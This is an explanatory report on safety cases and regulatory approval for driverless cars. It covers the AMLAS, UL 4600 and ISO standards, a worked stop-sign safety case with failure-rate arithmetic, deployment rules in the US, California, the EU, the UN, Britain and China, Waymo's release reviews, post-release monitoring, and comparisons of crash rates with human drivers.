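The developer fills in each template with its own claims and evidence. The staged structure helps an assessor find where support is missing. For example, if the second stage has no requirement for signs held by road workers, a good result in the fifth doesn't show that the model can detect them. AMLAS doesn't provide the target values. It also covers only the learned component, so the developer needs a separate argument for the rest of the car.

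### How a safety target becomes a test score

Hawkins also shows how a requirement for a car becomes one for a model. He starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which he gives no figure. From this he derives three example requirements for the camera software:

- It detects stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
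- It apparently may report a nonexistent sign in at most 1% of frames, though the wording is ambiguous.

The first requirement is measured per frame, so it doesn't limit how many signs the car misses completely. A detector that recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every frame but never recognises the twentieth still reaches 95%. The developer therefore also needs a requirement measured per encounter with a sign.

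Whether 80 metres is enough depends on the car's speed. If a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop within 80 metres from speeds up to about 84 kilometres an hour. From 60 miles an hour (97 kilometres an hour), the limit on many British country roads, it needs about 103 metres. A requirement that is safe in a city could therefore be unsafe outside it.

At ten frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false stop sign every ten seconds. The rest of the system would have to filter these out, for example by checking them against a map.

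Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one test score, an average precision of at least 90 out of 100. A detector that never finds 10% of the signs but raises no false alarms can score exactly 90, yet fail the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins states that the team must justify the score against all three original requirements. An assessor should check that justification carefully.

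### The whole vehicle

*UL 4600* covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It deals with the quality of the argument rather than the product itself. "We're not standardizing the product", says Philip Koopman, who helped develop the standard and is quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard lists many topics that developers have to consider, including systematic design defects and interactions with bicycles and construction vehicles, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

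According to UL (2023), the topics for a safety case include the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data in training, testing and field reports. A developer can't deal with a difficult topic just by excluding it from the operational design domain (ODD), because the safety case also has to show that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example of an ODD that excludes snow, the developer still has to show that the car can end its trip safely when snow arrives unexpectedly, perhaps by stopping in its lane. The developer also needs evidence that unexpected snow will be rare enough in that place for the stops to be an acceptable risk.

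UL 4600 doesn't cover how well people supervise a car, so it leaves out the main safeguard in driver assistance systems such as Tesla's. It covers remote staff only in part. In the Austin school bus incident, the safety case would have to state that the car relied on a remote agent's answer, but the standard doesn't specify how to train the agent or design the screen.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. According to UL Standards & Engagement, it sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Two developers could therefore both follow it with risk targets that differ by a factor of 100. Anyone comparing their cars needs to know those targets as well as which standard the developers followed.

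ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on the design, testing and later monitoring of a complete automated driving system (ADS). It covers automation levels 3 and 4. An annex applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to an ADS's learned components. The guidance exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, including the driverless taxis then on the road.

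*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a 2026 paper from SAE, argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for automation levels 3 to 5 and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 cover what is missing. Developers generally need several of these documents, because none covers hardware faults, training data and the whole vehicle in equal detail.

#### Current editions

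Most of these documents are under revision, so a safety case should name the edition it follows. This was their status in early October 2026:

| Document | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Comments on a working draft of Part 1 closed on 3 March 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 |
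| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | None listed |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | ISO marked it for revision in December 2025 |

UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would not appear before 2027. Part 1 was still a working draft in March 2026, so the new edition could take longer.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. ISO has abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it as a specification. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first part of a series of full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. This part will define the terms for the others.

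Readers can view UL 4600 online for free after registering. The public draft, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), is nearly identical to the first edition.

### A safety case for stop signs

Suppose a developer wants to support the claim that "the vehicle stops at stop signs in its operational design domain (ODD)". The ODD covers a group of cities by day and night, in rain but not snow, at speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour. The developer's target is no more than one missed sign per million encounters, with a separate target for cases where the vehicle recognises the sign but doesn't stop. The numbers in this example are invented.

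| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the recordings include the kinds of stop-sign encounter that occur in the ODD | List of attributes, counts of separate encounters, checks of untagged recordings | A kind of sign that the list leaves out, such as one on a gate |
| Detection: the camera software recognises the sign in time in all but 1 in 1,000 encounters | 4 misses in 10,000 independent approaches, at junctions outside the training data | Many misses in one condition, such as low sun |
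| Backup: when the camera misses a sign, the map supplies it in all but 1 in 1,000 cases | Survey of 3,000 randomly chosen permanent signs, all of them on the map | Signs that are missing from the map and hard for the camera |
| Response: once either source supplies the sign, the car stops at the line and moves off only when it is safe | Braking tests on wet roads, and simulations with the complete software | An update that changes when the car moves off |

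The data sub-claim has no miss rate of its own. It supports the assumption that the 10,000 test approaches represent the ODD. If the sub-claim is false, the detection miss rate may be wrong.

#### If testing is the only evidence

The developer could test the whole car instead of supporting each sub-claim. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the car misses no more than one sign per million would take about three million independent encounters without a miss.

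A large fleet can cover that distance quickly. At one stop sign per mile, Waymo's cars would pass three million stop signs in less than a week at their spring 2026 pace. It is harder to make sure the encounters are independent and to check each one for a miss.

Repeated junctions are a particular problem. If the three million approaches cover only 30,000 junctions, and the correlation between approaches to the same junction is again 0.1, the upper bound is about 11 misses per million. More drives past the same junctions can never bring the bound below 10 per million if the developer wants to apply the result to other junctions in the ODD.

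#### What independence is worth

With sub-claims, the developer seems to need much less testing. Four misses in 10,000 approaches give an upper bound of about 0.92 per 1,000 on the camera's miss rate. A survey of 3,000 signs with none missing from the map gives an upper bound of 1 per 1,000 on the map's miss rate. If the two fail independently, multiplying the bounds gives 0.92 missed signs per million, which meets the developer's target with 13,000 checks instead of three million.

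The saving holds only if the map and the camera fail independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a temporary stop sign that isn't on the map and that the camera also misses. This alone would cause 100 missed signs per million encounters, 100 times the target. The survey can't reveal the problem because it covers only permanent signs. The camera test would contain about one such encounter, which the team could easily mistake for an ordinary miss.

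The developer could instead measure directly how often the map supplies a sign that the camera missed. If the camera misses 1 sign in 1,000, the developer would need 3,000 camera misses without a map failure to show that the map fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. Collecting that many misses on ordinary drives would take three million sign encounters, the same number needed to test the whole car.

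Engineers can find camera misses faster by searching at roadworks and in low sun, as long as they correct for how often these conditions occur. They may also find and remove a reason the two sources fail together. For temporary signs, they could add a second detector that looks for road workers and make the car wait when it detects a worker. They could exclude roadworks from the operational design domain (ODD), but would then have to show that the car recognises new roadworks before it enters them.

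### Criticisms and replies

A developer writes a safety case to show that its system is safe, so it may look mainly for evidence that supports this conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined work on the safety case. A developer whose cars have driven millions of miles without a serious crash could make the same assumption.

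One remedy is for reviewers to list reasons why each claim might be false and then look for evidence that rules out each reason. For the claim that the system detects cyclists ahead at night, reviewers might ask whether all the tests used high beams, since two cars in the IIHS tests avoided a bicycle target with high beams but barely slowed with low ones. If nobody has tested the system with low beams, that doubt stays in the safety case as an open problem. This method makes known weaknesses harder to ignore, but it misses hazards that none of the reviewers has thought of.

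Critics also argue that safety cases turn into paperwork, because a team can write an entry for every topic in a standard without making the car safer. Hawkins's requirement for UK signs shows how this could happen. Deleting unsuitable German signs may leave a dataset that contains only UK signs but still lacks many that British drivers meet. Supporters of UL 4600 reply that it sets goals instead of prescribing a design, so developers have to explain why their evidence is enough. That helps only if an assessor reads the explanation and checks some of the original data, for example by choosing 50 UK signs at random and searching the dataset for them.

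Claims that two safeguards fail independently need particular attention, because multiplying their failure rates can make a small amount of testing look like millions of encounters. Using different suppliers or different kinds of sensor is not sufficient evidence of independence. An assessor can ask for a list of the encounters in which the first safeguard failed and check what the second one did in each. If the developer has no such list, it shouldn't multiply the two rates.

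Developers have reasons to keep parts of a safety case private, including trade secrets and details that could help someone attack the car, but the public then has to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence. NHTSA had to send Tesla a formal request to learn how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training and test data for its visibility monitor. A developer could publish its targets, its ODD, the number of test encounters in each slice and the unresolved problems without releasing its software or recordings.

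An independent assessor can examine the confidential parts. This works best if the assessor can choose which recordings to inspect, run new tests and report disagreements to someone other than the developer's managers. Formal independence does not guarantee a proper check. The review of the Nimrod safety case found that its independent adviser had failed to check the work properly.

A safety case also becomes outdated when the software or the roads change. ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument during operation, and the third edition of UL 4600 added requirements for what happens after an incident. For Waymo's August 2025 release, such a review would have required checking whether the new prediction method affected the claim that the car stays stopped for school buses.

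## Who approves deployment, and how the decision is checked afterwards

A safety case can keep an unsafe car off the road only if someone who can refuse permission reads it. Under US federal law, a company can deploy driverless cars without anyone outside the company assessing how well they detect signs and cyclists. California and the European Union require official permission first. The table compares the rules as of November 2026.

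| Place | Who judges before deployment | Safety case | Who outside the company can see perception data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | The manufacturer | Not required | NHTSA, if it investigates | In force |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Required | The DMV, as far as the company submits it or the DMV asks for it | Adopted April 2026, partly phased in |
| European Union | A national approval authority | A documented safety concept and an audit | The authority and its test service | In force since 2022, mostly for small numbers of vehicles |
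| Countries applying UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | Required | The authority, through its assessment and stored data | Adopted June 2026, probably in force from January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary | Left to later regulations | The government and its incident inspectors | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Likely, since the standard builds on the UN rules | Not yet clear | Standard awaiting approval in June 2026 |

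### US federal rules

A US manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lamps. No federal standard sets a detection rate for stop signs or cyclists.

Tesla certified its Cybercab in this way. The day after the taxi service began in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit of the "process and technical data" behind the certification, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). The audit concerns whether a car without a steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal meets the equipment standards, so passing it would not show whether the car detects cyclists in fog.

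A manufacturer whose design does not meet a standard can apply for a temporary exemption, normally for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Fewer companies may need one because NHTSA is rewriting standards that assume a human driver. In June 2026, it proposed to stop requiring manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles. In October, it proposed removing some requirements for manual lighting controls, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

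NHTSA also plans a rule on how driverless cars behave. The Office of Management and Budget lists it as a request for public comment, leading eventually to objective and repeatable tests of "behavioral competencies". NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends and let manufacturers know with certainty whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). But if developers know the tests in advance, they can tune their software to them. A fixed set of tests could catch a car that ignores ordinary stop signs but would provide little information about rare failures.

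Until then, NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports. Its standing order gives companies five days to report crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a car strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the crash description and software version confidential, as Tesla has done. The reports contain no sensor recordings, so the public can't tell from them when the software first detected a cyclist. NHTSA also depends on companies to file on time, and it is investigating Tesla for apparently failing to do so, according to ABC7 San Francisco.

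#### Two bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act would require federal standards for automated vehicles by September 2027, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. The bill would also replace NHTSA's standing order with a national crash database, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. An early draft required quarterly mileage figures from commercial services, which would help outsiders calculate crash rates. But companies would have 30 days to report a crash, or 10 days after learning of it, and states could not demand the same data directly, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*.

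The BUILD America 250 Act, a wider transport bill, covers commercial vehicles such as trucks. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* reports that a House committee, not the full House, advanced the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. Manufacturers would need a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the case would have to cover how the trucks detect vulnerable road users and recognize school buses, but manufacturers would still certify themselves.

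Neither bill appears to have become law by mid-November 2026. Campaigners were then petitioning Democrats to abandon the new transport bill, according to a headline listed alongside *Wednesday's Headlines Take the Off-Ramp* (Aued, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term in January 2027 will lapse.

### California's permits

California's DMV issued revised rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially. Cars must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*.

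The company must also submit a safety case. Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues explain in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* that the DMV can refuse a permit, or revoke it if the vehicles present an unreasonable risk. Some technical changes require a modified permit, so the DMV can examine them before cars use them.

The safety case matters more than the mileage because the minimum distance is long enough to expose a common fault but too short to rule out a rare one. If a car passes one stop sign per mile, 50,000 miles without a miss still leaves an upper bound of about 60 misses per million signs, even if every encounter is independent.

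Companies must file monthly reports of system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, according to Infobae's *California autorizó las pruebas y el despliegue comercial de camiones autónomos* (2026). These reports may omit missed signs and cyclists because a car that never detects a stop sign, for example, may not brake for it.

As a separate check, police can now send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must tell the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the car endangered someone, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. But police see only a small share of junctions, so the number of notices doesn't measure the miss rate.

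The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, are suing to overturn the truck rules. They filed the suit in August 2026, days before the DMV issued the first truck-testing permits to Aurora and Kodiak, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

### European and UN approval

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A national authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines its safety concept and tests the vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety-relevant events. The regulation originally limited approval to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

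An amendment would lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which an empty car parks itself. Its recitals, published by Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, call for extra safety requirements and tests in selected scenarios. Parking is a narrow, low-speed use, so the change wouldn't allow unlimited numbers of driverless taxis in the EU.

The UN rules cover a much wider range of vehicles and uses. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted matching rules under the 1958 and 1998 international agreements. Both sets require a safety case, an audited safety management system, monitoring after release and a data recorder in the vehicle. The car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone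 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules don't prescribe a single performance figure. So an authority must judge whether the evidence is good enough.

Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so one authority's decision can allow a car to be sold in many countries. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can recognise German signs well and Polish ones much worse. An authority approving a car for both countries therefore needs results from both.

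The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members are expected to start adopting such a regulation, in whole or in part, or to explain in writing why they can't. The UN vote therefore doesn't change what a manufacturer must do in the United States.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the date roughly one month after the vote, but a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives members six months to object to a new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists draft guidance on applying the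 rules. Officials prepared the draft for discussion in September.

#### What the recorder keeps

A May 2026 proposal for the UN rules would require vehicles to store camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The responsible working party later adopted a revised version. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images would cover most of its approach to a stop sign.

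Camera images alone can mislead an investigator. In the Tempe crash, radar detected the woman well before she became visible in the camera's recording. Investigators also need data from the other sensors and a record of what the software detected. A recorder that starts only after a crash or sudden braking won't capture a missed stop sign at an empty junction.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise self-driving vehicles. The government must set out safety principles under which these vehicles have to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. Inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame. The Act leaves much of the detail, including the evidence a company must submit,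 to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services earlier.

By June 2026, China had finished drafting a mandatory standard for automation levels 3 and 4 and begun the approval process, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). The draft adds standardised test scenarios to the UN approach of combining several kinds of test. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will also strengthen user training to prevent misuse. Standardised scenarios make vehicles easier to compare, but they have the same weakness as NHTSA's planned tests if developers know them in advance.

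### How Waymo approves a release

Where the law leaves the decision to the manufacturer, the company's own procedure is the main check before deployment. Waymo has published more about its procedure than most developers. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo describe the goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk". They look for hazards in three layers:

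- the vehicle's design, such as a camera that fails
- its driving behaviour, such as moving off while a school bus is loading
- its daily operation, such as a wrong answer from remote staff

They also assess whether the evidence is trustworthy and whether it supports the argument.

A second paper from Waymo, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), applies this to each new software release. Reviewers estimate the risk that would remain if the cars used the release, and compare the evidence with twelve criteria. These include predicted collision risk, interactions with vulnerable road users and compliance with traffic rules. The paper also describes how a company should organise the final decision. According to the paper, the criteria work only alongside sound safety management.

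Several criteria are better than a single predicted crash rate. The change behind Waymo's school-bus recall caused no known collisions, so a crash forecast could have missed the problem. A separate criterion for obeying traffic rules would have been more likely to reveal it, provided the tests included cars waiting at a stopped school bus.

The papers explain the method but don't give the evidence for a particular release. They don't publish the numerical thresholds, the number of test encounters in each slice or the share of cyclists the software missed. They also don't show how reviewers assessed the August 2025 release that led to the recall. An outsider can judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether a release met them comfortably, narrowly or only after managers accepted an exception.

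### Checking the cars after release

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the limit means the claim may be false. For the claim that a car stays stopped for school buses, an indicator could be the number of times per 10,000 buses that it moves off while the stop arm is out. Counting collisions with children would provide a warning much too late.

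Suppose a safety case allows one missed stop sign per million, and the fleet passes two million signs a week. The company then expects an average of two misses a week. If it investigates any week with seven or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every four years. If an update triples the miss rate, the weekly count has about a 39% chance of reaching seven, so the company will typically notice within three weeks. A tenfold increase would almost certainly trigger an investigation in the first week.

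Installing the update on only 5% of cars reduces the harm but slows detection. In ten weeks, those cars would miss about one sign at the old rate and three at the tripled rate, which is too small a difference to show whether the rate has changed. For failures that could kill someone, a company can set the limit at one event and suspend the update until it understands the cause.

The indicator works only if the company knows the number of encounters and can find the misses through maps, police notices or human review of randomly chosen recordings.

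When an indicator crosses its limit, the company can restore the previous software, keep cars away from the situation or stop the fleet. Restoring old software can bring back faults that the new version fixed, so it may be safer to keep cars from driving during school hours or in construction zones while engineers investigate.

#### When a regulator steps in

NHTSA usually starts an investigation after complaints or crash reports. It can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade it to an engineering analysis and then press the manufacturer to recall the vehicles. If a manufacturer finds a safety defect itself, it must notify NHTSA within five working days. After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it has over how Waymo's vehicles behave around school buses. These steps can take months or years, and the cars usually stay on the road in the meantime.

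Regulators can act faster under a permit system. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

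The DMV said that the video Cruise first showed it ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. It later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Perception data therefore helps a regulator only if the regulator gets the whole recording, and an authority that can download the data itself doesn't have to rely on the company to provide it.

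### How crash rates compare with human drivers

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo employees. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) calculates Waymo's crash rates from crash reports to NHTSA and mileage from Waymo, then compares them with rates for human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads. Waymo's later figures use a similar method but are company figures.

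| Outcome | Waymo miles | Reduction against human benchmark | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | 96% | 87% to 99% | Peer-reviewed, by Waymo |
| Crashes that injure cyclists | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | 82% | Excludes zero | Peer-reviewed, by Waymo |
| Crashes that injure cyclists | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 86% (9, against 65 expected) | 74% to 94% | Company figures; interval calculated from the count |

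The 2026 figures work out to 0.03 cyclist-injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.24 for human drivers. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the reduction relative to human drivers falls to 80%, with an interval of 61% to 91%.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check because they don't depend on police reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) reports two bodily injury liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. The count is small, but clearly below the expected number. The study doesn't report claims involving cyclists separately, and Waymo employees wrote it with the insurer Swiss Re.

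Researchers outside the companies have less data. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), a University of Central Florida study, found that automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash than human-driven ones in most of the situations it examined. But their odds were about five times as high at dawn or dusk, and about twice as high in turns. The researchers had crash records but not the miles driven in each condition, so they couldn't calculate a crash rate at dusk. Their results still give regulators a reason to ask Waymo and other companies for separate figures by light and manoeuvre.

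### Is a good average enough?

Developers argue that a fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do should operate even if it has known faults. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Kalra and Groves (2017), modelled this choice. In most of its scenarios, introducing cars when they were only 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

Waymo's cyclist figures strongly support this argument. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a competent driver would do better than average. But even if careful driving cut the expected number of cyclist-injury crashes by a third, the number would still be about 43, or 29 without the correction for unreported crashes. Both are well above 17, the top of the interval for Waymo's nine crashes.

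Koopman accepts that average risk matters but argues that a low average isn't enough. He and William Widen, a law professor, propose in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a safe vehicle must also respect legal and ethical limits. On this view, a company can't use good driving elsewhere to excuse a repeated dangerous act, just as a motorist who has never had a crash still can't ignore school buses.

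An average can hide a risk to one group. Suppose that one of the 65 cyclists in the human benchmark was pulling a trailer, and three of Waymo's nine were (these trailer numbers are invented). Waymo would still have 86% fewer cyclist-injury crashes than the benchmark, but three times as many involving trailers. With so few crashes, chance could explain the increase, so engineers would have to test the vehicles with trailers to find out whether there was a defect.

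Crash figures also leave out dangerous acts that hurt nobody. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, had no known effect on its injury rate. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so to compare them with Waymo, regulators would need the number of illegal passes per school bus encountered for both. Even a lower rate for Waymo wouldn't justify leaving a known fault in place, because one software update can correct every car.

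The critics are right that the mileage is too small to draw firm conclusions about deaths. Waymo's total in June 2026 was still just short of the distance Kalra and Paddock's test requires, and that test assumes nobody dies. City driving may also be less deadly per mile than the national average, which would raise the mileage needed. Fewer injuries make fewer deaths likely but don't guarantee them, because a car could avoid thousands of minor crashes and still fail in a rare situation at high speed.

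The injury figures support letting Waymo's fleet operate where it has built up its record, but a repeated failure is a reason to restrict the cars in the situation where it occurs. California's new rules let the DMV impose targeted restrictions when public safety requires them, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. For example, the DMV could keep a company's cars off school-bus routes at certain hours until the company shows that its fix works, without giving up the lower injury rate everywhere else.
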